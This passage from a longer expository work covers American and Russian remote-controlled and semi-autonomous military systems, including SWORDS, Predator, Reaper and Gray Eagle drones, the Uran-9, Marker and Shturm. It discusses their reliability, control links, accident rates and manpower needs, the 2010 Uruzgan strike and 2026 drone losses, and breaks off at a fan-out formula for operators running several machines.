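In April 2008, *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield almost immediately, and quoted Fahey's understanding that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) then said that the robots had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers, although Fahey did not say where the gun pointed in the words it quoted.

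The report that SWORDS had been withdrawn from Iraq was wrong. Fahey wrote in an email to Danger Room, reported in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), that the robots were still deployed, and the manufacturer agreed. The Army had only restricted them to fixed positions.

SWORDS sometimes moved without a command, but accounts differ on when and how. Foster-Miller acknowledged three cases, all before the 2006 certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. The company then added backup wiring and double-soldered the connections. In the third case, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid backwards.

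Fahey, however, said that the turret had moved. Almost a decade later, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* described a chassis that moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. If Magnuson's timing is right, the demonstration came after the certification and may be a fourth case that the company left out. Fahey and Foster-Miller agree that no SWORDS ever fired by itself.

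The causes that Foster-Miller gave were ordinary electrical and mechanical faults. None involved a decision by the robot, since SWORDS was remote-controlled. Such faults would have been a nuisance on an unarmed TALON, but on a robot with a machine gun they were enough that, in Fahey's words, "everybody lost confidence in it."

The Army had authorised 80 more SWORDS but never requested the money for them. Fahey warned that a serious accident could keep armed ground robots out of service for 10 to 20 years, but mistrust had much the same effect without one. Magnuson later found no armed ground robots in the American inventory, although a successor to SWORDS called MAARS had performed well in a 2010 demonstration. Armed ground robots were used more widely in Ukraine after 2022.

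### Should the Army have armed them?

Supporters wanted an armed robot to go around corners and enter buildings ahead of soldiers, at a time when only bombs caused more battlefield casualties than gunfire. Shay opposed this even for a robot that worked perfectly. A robot's camera has a narrower and less detailed view than a person's eyes, which makes it harder to tell an insurgent from a civilian. One reply is that an operator under cover can wait to be sure before firing, but because the radio range is short, the operator may also be in danger and has to watch the surroundings as well as the screen.

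Shay also argued that a machine firing inside someone's home would turn Iraqis and Afghans against the forces that needed their support, and would suggest that Americans would rather endanger civilians than risk their own soldiers. This objection is more specific to the wars of the time than the one about cameras. It applies less to an open battle between two armies, where there may be few civilians to persuade.

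### Doctrine and logistics

Quinn saw a circular problem in the Army's treatment of SWORDS. The Army had no agreed tactics for armed robots, but it couldn't work them out until it had enough robots to train with. Singer similarly found that the United States was buying unmanned systems in growing numbers with no overall doctrine for how to use them and how they fit together. When researchers for DARPA asked officers what mattered for the future of robots in war, strategy and doctrine ranked third from the bottom.

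One Army unit in Iraq received a small Raven drone with no instructions on when or how to use it. The soldiers experimented with it, attached a sticker in Arabic offering a reward for its return, and lost it within days.

Foster-Miller executives told Singer that the Army had no plan for supporting its robots and was "just bootstrapping it". The project office's own 2011 roadmap largely supports this complaint. According to the roadmap, the Army lacked adequate doctrine for maintaining robots and had no military occupation dedicated to supporting them. The repair detachments, staffed by serving troops, reservists and contractors, stood outside the normal force structure and had not been made permanent. This wartime improvisation still worked well, and the Baghdad repair shop could return a robot to work within hours.

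### After the withdrawals

In June 2008, StrategyPage's *Not Ready For Prime Time Robots* (2008) reported that the Army had contracted for 7,000 more PackBots and TALONs. It predicted that most would never arrive, because bombings in Iraq had fallen sharply, the Taliban made little use of roadside bombs, and the contracts allowed cancellation. This underestimated the need for robots in Afghanistan. By March 2010, according to Hiatt, the repair detachment in Iraq had sent about 500 robots to Afghanistan to meet what its commander called a critical need.

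In 2013, the U.S. Army planned to keep 2,700 ground robots for the time being and dispose of more than 2,469 older ones, according to an Army briefing. This was partly because demand fell as American troops left Afghanistan with no new war to follow. An Army official quoted in *Reserve component sailors use a Talon Mark 2* (2013) also said many robots had worn out after seven or eight years. According to IDGA's *Army Seeks to Unleash a New Breed of Robot*, the Army had spent more than $700 million on small robots with few parts in common, which made the fleet awkward to maintain.

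Some of the remaining business was repairs and upgrades. ASDNews' *QinetiQ North America Wins 2 TALON Contracts* (2014) announced an Army order worth over $17.5 million for TALON spare parts and improvements. QinetiQ North America, which had bought Foster-Miller, was refurbishing robots it had sold during the wars.

A decline was likely because of how the robots were funded. The project office paid for TALON entirely from war funding and in 2011 had no long-term plan to maintain it. It intended to support PackBot only until overseas operations ended. To last in peacetime, a robot needed a place in the regular budget, justified by a formal requirement. The urgent requests had saved time by skipping the formal requirements process, which the Army then had to begin as the war money was running out.

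New programmes moved much more slowly. Magnuson reports in *Slow Pace of Robot Acquisition Programs Frustrates End Users* that the Navy's programme to replace PackBot and TALON was entering its seventh year without fielding a robot, and that the Air Force had left it because of the delays.

Other uses might have kept orders up, but they had not developed. StrategyPage reported that infantry found PackBot and TALON too heavy to carry around a battlefield. *Efforts to Field New Kinds of Ground Robots Have Had Little Success* (Magnuson, 2010) found that uses beyond bomb disposal had not reached either war, partly because senior leaders were reluctant to accept them. The military had bought thousands of teleoperated robots within a few years because of roadside bombs, but this success did little to convince it that it needed robots for anything else. The Army's next medium-sized robot, expected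 in 2019, was meant to detect explosives and chemical, biological, radioactive and nuclear threats, according to *U.S. Army Turning to Robot Soldiers* (Defaiya, 2018).

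## Predator, Reaper and Gray Eagle as aircraft flown from the ground

A PackBot operator in an Iraqi town had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, but the pilots of the large drones overhead were often in Nevada. The United States flew three main models of armed drone in these wars, all made by General Atomics. The Air Force's MQ-1 Predator entered service in 1996 and had a wingspan of 17 metres. The MQ-9 Reaper is larger and can stay over an area for up to 24 hours. The Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, first deployed in 2009.

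These aircraft don't need constant steering. A Predator could fly itself between preset points on a map, but a person had to aim its camera and mark targets with its laser, according to the National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005). In the terms used for ground robots, the Predator navigated under supervised autonomy, while its camera was teleoperated.

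### Two crews for one flight

The Air Force divides each flight between two crews, an arrangement it calls remote-split operation. A launch and recovery crew at an airfield near the fighting controls the takeoff over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight to the aircraft. According to Air Force Reserve Command, this crew then switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands control to a mission crew, usually in the United States. The mission crew has a pilot, a sensor operator for the cameras and a mission intelligence coordinator. After the patrol, they hand the aircraft back to the local crew for landing.

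The Air Force needed the local crew because of the satellite delay. "The time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft," a Predator pilot in Southwest Asia told U.S. Air Forces Central.

A command from the mission crew travels roughly as follows:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and a computer in the control station turns the movement into data.
2. For flights over the Middle East, a fibre-optic cable carries the data under the Atlantic to a relay station at Ramstein air base in Germany.
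3. A dish there sends the data up to a satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, which passes it down to the aircraft.
4. The aircraft's computer moves the control surfaces. The camera films the result, and the video returns by the same route.

A radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to cover 36,000 kilometres. The command and the video each go up and down once, so the round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds, which agrees with Shay's estimate. The cable, encryption and video compression add more delay, and common estimates of the total are one to two seconds.

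The signal delay between aircraft and pilot matters a great deal near a runway, though it hardly matters at 6,000 metres. An aircraft approaching at 70 knots travels about 18 metres in half a second. If a gust tips a wing, the pilot sees the tilt late and the correction arrives later still. If the wing has levelled by itself by then, the correction tips it the other way.

If the satellite link fails altogether, the aircraft follows a route that its crew loaded beforehand, often to a holding point where they can try to regain contact. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) describes an Army crew that loaded the lost-link settings incorrectly and failed to point an antenna at the ground terminal. The aircraft flew until it ran out of fuel.

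### The people behind one patrol

Keeping a Predator over one place around the clock took far more people than the two or three in the control station. With eight-hour shifts, three seats required nine people a day, and leave, training and days off raised the number further. The launch crew also worked in shifts. A continuous patrol needed about four aircraft, because some were in transit or under repair while one was on station, and mechanics maintained all of them. Analysts watched the video the whole time it was coming in.

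The Predator took many people to operate. In December 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that the Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one in the air for 24 hours. The figure was about 300 for the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, and fewer than 100 for a mission by an F-16 fighter. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, since a fighter's mission usually lasts only a few hours.

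An aircraft flown from the ground still needs a pilot, but pilot fatigue no longer limits the length of a flight. Commanders therefore asked for longer flights, which needed more shifts. Remote-split operation then added a second crew, though it also let most of the people stay at home. The cameras created more work because they film all day and the video is useful only if somebody watches it.

In *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*, Galdorisi and Volner (2018) call manpower the largest cost in owning any military system and say that the military sought more autonomous machines to reduce it. Automating the flying could save only part of that cost, since most of the 168 people were not flying the aircraft. Even if one pilot could control several drones (engineers call this number fan-out), each drone would still need mechanics and someone to interpret its video.

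### Landing by hand and landing by computer

Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand, using the direct radio link and a camera view. The Army gave Gray Eagle an automatic take-off and landing system. *MQ-1C Gray Eagle UAS*, a report from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), lists tracking units and antennas among the system's ground equipment. These follow the aircraft near the runway while its autopilot flies the approach.

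Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, date the first automated landings to 1937 and note that airlines have used them since the mid-1960s. By the early 2000s, Global Hawk could taxi, take off, fly its mission and land after a single keystroke. The Predator lacked such automation partly because it began as a technology demonstration, which the Air Force rushed into service before the control station and training had matured.

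In a statement carried by Unmanned Systems Technology (2013), a General Atomics executive said that the last 10,000 automatic take-offs and landings by the Army's Gray Eagle had caused no significant damage. This is encouraging, but General Atomics made the aircraft and was selling it, and the figure excludes earlier take-offs and landings.

To judge whether automation made Gray Eagle safer, we need accident rates. The services call their worst accidents "Class A". In 2018 the Air Force's criteria were at least $2 million in damage, a lost aircraft, a death or a permanent total disability. Army Times gave the Army's damage threshold that year as more than $1 million. Recent rates come from Air Force Times and the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025). A fiscal year (FY) starts in October of the previous calendar year.

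| Aircraft and period | What counts | Rate per 100,000 flight hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, five years to FY2005 | Aircraft lost | 14.2 | Jaussi and Hoffmann |
| All Air Force drones, FY2016 | Class A | 3.58 | Air Force Times |
| All Air Force drones, FY2023 | Class A | 2.91 | Air Force Times |
| Gray Eagle, average of five years to FY2024 | Class A | 6.03 | U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center |
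| Gray Eagle, FY2024 | Class A | 1.55 | U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center |

Accident rates usually fall as a fleet gains hours, so Jaussi and Hoffmann argue that a fair comparison must take aircraft at the same stage. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* reports such a fall for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. The Predator's accident rate in the first row is more than twice Gray Eagle's in the fourth, but the Predator fleet was young in those years and had flown only about 140,000 hours by the end of them. In the third row, the Air Force's drones look safer than Gray Eagle, although Air Force crews still landed many of them by hand.

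Gray Eagle's accident rate for a single year means little because one accident can change it sharply. The FY2024 rate of 1.55 represents one accident in 64,516 hours. After one accident early in the next fiscal year, the rate stood at 10.19.

Army Times reviewed 35 Class A accidents to Gray Eagles between 2011 and 2017. At least 11 appeared to come from engine trouble and seven from lost links. Four aircraft did something their operators had not commanded, three hit mountains, and two ran out of fuel while holding. Automatic landing would have prevented few of these accidents. An Army general also pointed out that an engine failure is worse for a drone because nobody is aboard to take the controls and land it gently.

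Accident figures give no sign that automation made human error a much smaller factor in Gray Eagle accidents than in Predator and Reaper accidents. A study in Jaussi and Hoffmann's review found human error in 42 percent of 52 Class A accidents to Predators and Reapers from 2004 to 2012. Koch blames human error for an average of 41 percent of Gray Eagle accidents over the five years to 2021. Koch's figure includes less serious accidents, and investigators may have defined error differently, so the closeness of the two figures is partly coincidence.

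Automation may well have made Gray Eagle's landings safer, but these figures can't show it because they cover whole flights. The two aircraft also differ in their engines and crews. The Air Force used officers trained as pilots, while the Army used enlisted operators. A proper test would compare only landing accidents, using the same damage threshold and the same stage in each fleet's life.

Automation changed the mistakes that people made. In one of Koch's examples, a crew failed to load terrain data into the control station and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another crew ignored an ice warning, and the aircraft couldn't get enough lift to take off. These crews needed to set up the aircraft's systems correctly and respond to warnings, rather than be better at manual flying.

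The Air Force has since adopted automatic landing, mostly for a different reason. *SLR*, an Air Force article by Munguia, describes a system that lets a distant crew taxi, launch and land a Reaper by satellite while the autopilot flies the aircraft. A portable unit for the mechanics replaces the local cockpits and antennas, and the Air Force plans eventually to stop all manual take-offs and landings. *Air Force Conducts First of Its Kind Combat Refuel of CENTCOM Drone*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a squadron in Florida used the method during combat operations in Southwest Asia, where a transport aircraft refuelled its Reaper.

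This lets a Reaper use airfields that have no launch crew, and it exposes fewer people to attack. Munguia writes that the distant crew can intervene immediately if something goes wrong, but their commands are still subject to the satellite delay, which is why the Air Force did not assign manual landings to such crews.

### The strike in Uruzgan

None of this automation selected targets. On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours. An American special forces team was operating with Afghan soldiers several kilometres away, and its commander feared the convoy was coming to attack them.

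In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reconstructed the morning, largely from a transcript of the Predator crew's conversations. The crew looked for weapons and counted men of military age. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported by text message that they could see children. The crew doubted it, and the analysts later changed the description to adolescents. A crew member said that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

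The ground commander approved an attack. The pilots aboard two Army Kiowa helicopters fired on the vehicles and stopped when they noticed women among the survivors. The passengers were civilians. The military command first said that as many as 23 had died and 12 were injured. The newspaper later reported an American count of 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including two small boys.

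Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the command, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew. He also faulted command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that the convoy was not a threat.

People flew the drone, interpreted its video, approved the attack and fired the weapons. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish analyzing information from choosing an action, and here the analysis failed first. The commander could have stopped the attack at any moment, but he had little reason to because he believed he was looking at an enemy force. A person already approved each shot, so a rule requiring that approval would have made no difference.

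The distance between Nevada and Afghanistan may have contributed to the error, because the crew knew the convoy only through a camera and could not question anyone in it. But the helicopter pilots, who had received the same description of the target, were there in person and still fired. This suggests that a wrong description can mislead people who are much closer. One strike isn't enough to establish how often such errors happen, or whether crews in ordinary aircraft make fewer of them.

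### More video than people could watch

Several audiences watched the Uruzgan video at once over a network that was under strain. The National Research Council's committee had found in 2005 that the main obstacles to wider use of drones were limited communications capacity, incompatible equipment and the handling of images.

The commands and aircraft data needed for flying take only a few hundred kilobits per second, while camera and radar data take far more. The military's standard data link could send 200 kilobits per second up to an aircraft and bring 10.71, 137 or 274 megabits per second down. In 2005, only the slowest of the three downlink rates was secure, though it was still more than 50 times the uplink rate. The link worked by line of sight, out to about 200 kilometres.

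Beyond that range a drone needed a satellite, which had much less spare capacity. The Navy was then leasing commercial satellite links of about two megabits per second for its ships and using them partly for drone imagery. The committee expected demand to exceed the military's own satellite capacity even after planned upgrades. Adding drones to the network could make each user's picture worse or delay it.

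The Pentagon could either pay for more capacity, as the supporters of network-centric warfare wanted, or process more of the data on the aircraft and send only what mattered. The second option needs software that can identify what matters, and it risks discarding something a person would have wanted to see.

More capacity increased the amount of video that people had to watch. The New York Times reported in January 2010 that Air Force drones had collected about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in the previous year. One person watching for eight hours a day would need more than 70 years to watch it all. Most of the video showed nothing of interest, but someone still had to watch it to find the parts that did.

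By then analysts were in shorter supply than aircraft, which created demand for software that could search video. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort, began in 2017 and used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Such software could spare analysts hours of watching empty road. It might not have helped in Uruzgan, where people had already found the convoy and were arguing about who was in it. A program that reliably recognised children might have changed the outcome if the crew had believed it.

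### Losses over Yemen and Iran

For most of their service, Predators and Reapers flew where the enemy could do little against aircraft at height. In Yemen, however, Houthi forces destroyed at least a dozen Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. Losses were much heavier in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

Air Force officials put Reaper losses over Iran at about two dozen in May, and The Washington Times (2026) cited 28 in June. By September, Defense One's *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (2026) reported at least 45 losses, about a quarter of the fleet. The Air Force had 182 Reapers at the end of fiscal 2025 and about 135 in May. That drop is larger than the losses over Iran reported by then, so other losses or retirements must explain part of it.

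Crewed aircraft were also lost or damaged in the war. *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft* (Lendon, 2026) reports a Congressional Research Service count of 81 American aircraft of all kinds destroyed or damaged. Commanders were readier to risk Reapers because no pilot dies when one is shot down. But each Reaper cost $30 million to $50 million, so the Air Force could not afford to lose many. It also could not easily buy more, because General Atomics had closed the production line in 2025. *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports that restarting the line would take two to three years.

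The Air Force now wants an attritable drone, meaning one that is reusable but cheap enough to risk losing. It plans to buy at least 180 of them, called the Massed Modular Aircraft. In December 2026 the Pentagon chose seven companies to build prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026). Flight tests should begin in late 2028. The drone is meant to carry 2,800 pounds and reach targets 2,300 nautical miles away without refuelling.

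The planned price is about $10 million, but Defense One notes that this covers only the bare airframe. The Reaper's $30 million to $50 million includes sensors, so the real saving will be smaller than the difference between these prices. One general suggested leaving the most expensive sensors off drones sent into heavy defences. That would reduce the cost of losing one, but good sensors were much of the reason for sending a Reaper.

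General Atomics argues that the Reaper's endurance, sensors and weapons are hard to match, and officials agree that it did valuable work over Iran. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to limit retirements and buy more. Even so, the losses are a stronger argument for cheaper aircraft than for a larger fleet, because every extra drone in the air needs a crew, satellite capacity and analysts. Unless software reduces those needs, the Air Force may be able to buy more aircraft than it can use.

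The Army is still receiving Gray Eagles while it prepares to replace them. Terrill (2026), in *Arizona Guard first to field Gray Eagle 25M drone*, reports that the Arizona National Guard will get eight of the newest version by September 2027 and four more by the end of 2029. The Army wants the successor to be able to take off vertically or from a short strip, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Plans Gray Eagle Replacement RFP Soon*.

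## The Uran-9 ground robot in Syria

The US Army kept its three SWORDS robots behind sandbags in Iraq. About ten years later, Russia sent the Uran-9, an armed robot far heavier than SWORDS, to Syria, where Russian forces were fighting for Bashar al-Assad's government. In April 2018, a researcher from Russia's defence ministry told a conference in St Petersburg that the robot could not do its job.

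### The robot and its control vehicle

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank. It weighs 12 tons and is five metres long, according to Kohanets in *From Hype to Humiliation*. It carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rockets. Its armour stops small-arms fire and shell splinters, and its top speed is about 35 km/h on a road and 24 km/h across country. The operator sees through daylight and thermal cameras, and a warning device detects lasers aimed at the robot.

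According to Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle*, a full system has two Uran-9 robots, a transporter and a mobile control station. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the American research organisation CNA, describes teams of three or four robots in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018). He gives the intended control range as three kilometres, or up to six for a team, which would have kept the operators out of range of most infantry weapons.

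The Uran-9 was essentially a teleoperated machine. Kohanets credits it with a limited ability to act alone if the signal fails, and even to find and engage an enemy without manual direction. But Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, cites Russian military authors who wrote in 2019 that only a human, working by remote control, was trusted to decide whether to open fire.

### The report from Syria

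The researcher was Andrei Anisimov of the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute. Bendett gives the fullest English-language analysis of Anisimov's findings, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* adds some of the counts in the table.

| Part of the system | What Anisimov reported |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 metres on average, among low-rise buildings |
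| Control link | 17 losses of up to one minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
| Cameras | Could find and identify targets no more than 2 km away |
| Device for spotting enemy sights | Failed to detect them and often gave false signals |
| 30 mm cannon | Six delays and one complete failure; could fire only when the robot stood still |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, needing frequent field repairs |

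The Uran-9's control range was between a tenth and a sixth of the advertised figure. The 17 short interruptions add up to 17 minutes at most, while the two long ones could have lasted three hours in total. We can't calculate how often the link failed, because neither account gives the number of robots or how long they ran. Neither mentions jamming, so buildings and poor radios may have caused all the interruptions.

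These figures all come from one talk, and Bendett added "if true". Later accounts mostly repeat the talk, though they can look like independent confirmation. The British arms company BAE Systems put the limit of the robot's sensors at 1.25 miles, which is Anisimov's figure of two kilometres converted to miles. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives a control range of 33 to 54 metres among high-rise buildings, apparently a garbled version of the same finding.

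Some observers doubted that the Uran-9 had fought in Syria. SOFREP, an American military news site, pointed out that reports from Syria had often shown the Uran-6, an unarmed mine-clearing robot, but never the Uran-9 in combat, although Russia wanted publicity for it to win export orders. But an industry source quoted in the encyclopedia article *Uran 9* claimed that it had "demonstrated high performance" there.

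Anisimov's account is more believable than the industry's because he gave figures and worked for the customer. His institute may still have had an interest in the outcome, because Cranny-Evans (2021) reports that it developed the concept for another armed robot, the Shturm, with the tank manufacturer Uralvagonzavod.

### Why the robot needed people close behind it

An enemy can hit the control vehicle with a machine gun or a shoulder-fired rocket at 300 to 500 metres. The crew would therefore need armour and probably infantry to protect them, even though the robot was meant to keep soldiers away from the fighting.

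Losing the link is also more serious for the Uran-9 than for a PackBot. An enemy can use an hour and a half to destroy a stationary robot or capture its weapons, whereas a bomb stays where it is while the PackBot's operator tries to reconnect. Bendett warned in a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute that soldiers might have to retrieve a damaged robot, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

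The Uran-9 also lacked stabilisation. In a modern tank, stabilisers keep the gun and sights pointing at the same spot while the hull pitches over rough ground. Without them, the operator has to stop the robot to see properly or fire the cannon, and each stop makes it an easier target. Bendett later noticed a sign of the problem in a publicity video, where the robot fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only while standing still.

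In open country, the two-kilometre limit on the cameras would waste much of the range of the robot's missiles, though it would matter little in a town, where buildings block the view anyway. False signals from the device for spotting enemy sights also made the operator's job harder. Anisimov warned more generally that an operator who has to follow many cameras and sensors from a safe distance may have trouble understanding the situation and responding in time.

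A crew inside a vehicle can often clear a jammed gun or deal with a loose roller. When a robot has the same problem, someone has to drive out to it, or the operator has to bring it back using the same unreliable link, so both mechanics and operators have to stay near the fighting.

Anisimov drew much the same conclusion. He wanted such robots to work only alongside other units, with repair crews close by. He thought they would do best in a single attack on a fortified position, preferably firing from a fixed spot. This advice is awkward because the robot is expensive and he would have it used almost like ammunition. He also expected that robots would be unable to fight effectively in ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years.

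The Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, did better in the same war. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) describes it as a five-ton machine that an operator can control from up to 1,500 metres away and that can keep going after a mine explodes beside it. In mine clearing, as in bomb disposal, the robot can usually stop and wait when something goes wrong.

### How much one trial proves

The Uran-9's cannon and running gear faults and its lack of stabilisers are poor grounds for judging armed robots in general. Crewed vehicles have had reliable cannons, running gear and stabilisers for decades, and a better-built Uran-9 could have them too. Bendett thought such faults would be unsurprising in a first combat trial, but he saw so many at once as a sign of wider problems in Russian development.

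The short range and the operator's limited understanding of the scene are harder to blame on one manufacturer. Anisimov listed short communication range, low autonomy and the difficulty of telling friend from foe as problems for such robots everywhere. His point about range fits American experience in Iraq, where operators in towns had to stay even closer to their much smaller robots.

His forecast of 10 to 15 years was too broad to be based on one design. The Lowy Institute reports that a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days, well before the earliest date he gave. This only partly contradicts his forecast, because guarding a position is close to the static use he recommended. The Syrian trial is good evidence against sending a heavy teleoperated robot to attack through a town, at least with a radio like the Uran-9's, but weak evidence against using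 a small armed robot that mostly stays in one place.

### A better link or more autonomy

Anisimov's proposed remedies included secure communication channels and navigation equipment that could work with "a high degree of autonomy", even without satellite signals.

A better link, perhaps through a relay or satellite, would let the control vehicle stay further back and might prevent most of the interruptions, though jamming could still cut the link. With more autonomy, the robot could drive itself to cover or return to the last place where the radio worked. It would then need the link less of the time, but would still need it whenever a person had to approve a shot.

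Russian military thinkers had reasons to take this dependence seriously. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) found that they discussed robots as part of network-centric warfare, which they had studied closely in its American form. They judged that the American version was suited to fighting weaker opponents, whereas Russia needed one for use against a stronger, high-technology enemy that could attack the network. They also expected autonomy to develop gradually, at a different pace for each function.

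Thomas cites a 2017 forecast in a Russian army journal that robots would make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. The forecast resembles the American goal of one-third by 2015, and the Uran-9's results a year later made it look just as optimistic.

Russia's main experiment with autonomy was the Marker, a test vehicle of about three tons. The Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to DARPA, developed it with the company Android Technologies. Bendett's 2023 article describes a 2021 test in which several Markers drove themselves through forested terrain to a preset destination. One version launches a drone on a power cable to a height of 150 metres. The Marker's promoters said the drone could see 15 to 20 kilometres from that height. The cable protects the drone from jamming, but the ground vehicle must still either communicate with its operator or operate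 autonomously.

In February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that several Markers had arrived in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. He promised to load them with images of targets and arm them against Western tanks. Bendett thought the robots would be best used for observation from behind cover, and that an attack on tanks would probably fail. He also suspected that the deployment was partly self-promotion by Rogozin. It was unclear whether the operator would steer the Marker, approve its targets or only supervise it. Crossing a quiet forest had done little to prepare the robot for a battlefield full of drones.

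### What became of the Uran-9

The Russian army bought the Uran-9 despite the report. Task & Purpose quotes the director of Kalashnikov, the robot's manufacturer, as saying the army had adopted it, and Kohanets dates the adoption to 2019. But Janes (2021) reports that General Oleg Salyukov, head of the ground forces, still expected to accept it in 2022 for "experimental military service". The manufacturer may have been referring to a formal approval that came well before regular use.

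The army did use some Uran-9s at Zapad-2021, a large exercise. Shephard Media's *Russia tests new materiel at Zapad 2021 exercise* reports that they fired on infantry and vehicles three to five kilometres away, and includes a photograph of one dug into a firing position. In Syria, the robot's cameras could not identify targets that far away. Either the manufacturer had improved the cameras or other units were finding the targets, perhaps the smaller Nerekhta robots that were scouting in the same exercise. Using the Uran-9 from a dug-in position was close to what Anisimov had recommended.

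Bendett told Janes that the ministry was considering the Uran-9 as fully expendable, and would have to find a role in which losing such an expensive robot didn't strain the budget too much. The ministry apparently found no such role in Ukraine, where Kohanets reports no verified combat use since the full-scale invasion of 2022. Kohanets also reports no public export contract.

### Small robots at the front, a heavy one in development

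In Ukraine, Russian units turned instead to small tracked robots, some built in improvised workshops. Arming them did not work well at first. Charter97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*, which repeats a Forbes report, describes a failed attack by at least two robots with grenade launchers on a Ukrainian brigade near the ruined city of Bakhmut.

Small robots have been used far more often to carry supplies. Drones now attack almost anything that moves within several kilometres of the front, so both armies use remote-controlled vehicles for the last part of the journey. Russia's best-known model is the Kurier. A supply robot doesn't need a stabilised cannon or a way to tell friend from foe, and losing one costs much less than losing a 12-ton fighting vehicle. It still needs a link to its operator. Lenta.ru's *Российским боевым «Курьером» поуправляют со смартфона* (2026) reports that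 operators can now control a Kurier from a smartphone, which may make it easier to use but doesn't remove that need. The Kurier also depends on foreign parts, and InformNapalm's *Kurier UGV* (2026) traces Chinese electronics and batteries to its developers.

Ukrainian counts of destroyed Russian ground robots give some idea of the scale, though they come from the opposing side. *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the General Staff had counted 1,306 by 3 May. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives a total of 3,213 by 23 November, an increase of about nine a day. The figure of over 4,000 hits in one year is higher than the General Staff's total for the whole war, but both can be right if many of the hits did not destroy the robot. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to put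 soldiers and armoured vehicles back into supply runs.

Russia is still pursuing heavy robots. The Shturm is a converted tank for fighting in towns. *На учениях ВС РФ появился штурмовой робот-танк. Что о нем известно* (Российская газета, 2026) traces it to experience in Syria. One version has a shortened gun that doesn't catch on buildings and a bulldozer blade for clearing rubble. The Shturm is far more heavily protected than the Uran-9. The army showed it at the Center-2026 exercise in October.

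In Российская газета's *Безэкипажный танк с Урала* (2026), a designer says that three Shturm robots work with a well-protected control vehicle that drives close to the fighting. Its commander sets the route and targets, and the robots are meant to carry on even when the enemy jams their communications. The designers have not given the machine the "firing button", so it's unclear how a jammed robot would get permission to shoot. They hope eventually to control it from far away through Rassvet, a planned Russian satellite network. Until then, the Shturm's design includes the nearby crewed vehicle that the Uran-9 turned out to need.

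Accounts of the Shturm's performance conflict. According to Гордеев's *Евкуров* (2026), deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov called the crewless tanks highly effective and said the ministry was preparing separate units of them. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Shturm Heavy Robotic System During Military Exercises* (2026) relays a Defence Blog report, based on unnamed Russian sources, that the robot repeatedly lost its radio link. According to that report, the organisers put a driver inside for the demonstration before President Vladimir Putin, and the vehicle still got stuck in a muddy ditch. The Shturm still has seats for a crew, so a driver can get in easily. The Defence Blog account is third-hand and comes through a Ukrainian outlet, but the tank historian Andriy Tarasenko also described the Shturm losing its connection behind folds in the ground.

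## One operator and several machines

A PackBot needed one operator, and a Predator needed a crew. Such machines can keep soldiers out of danger, but they don't reduce the number of people an army needs unless one person can run several. In 2010 Carreno and colleagues argued that manpower costs would force the American services to move beyond "one-man, one-joystick, one-vehicle". They wanted a single operator to direct a group of vehicles that would coordinate among themselves. They called this coordination self-synchronization, the term Cebrowski's office had used for soldiers.

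Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can run at once without losing performance. Researchers have a simple formula for it that predicts real operations poorly but shows what has to improve before fan-out can rise.

### The formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls too low. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

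Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT minutes, and it occupies the operator for IT of those minutes. The operator can therefore fit (NT + IT) / IT robots into one cycle, which is the same as:

Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

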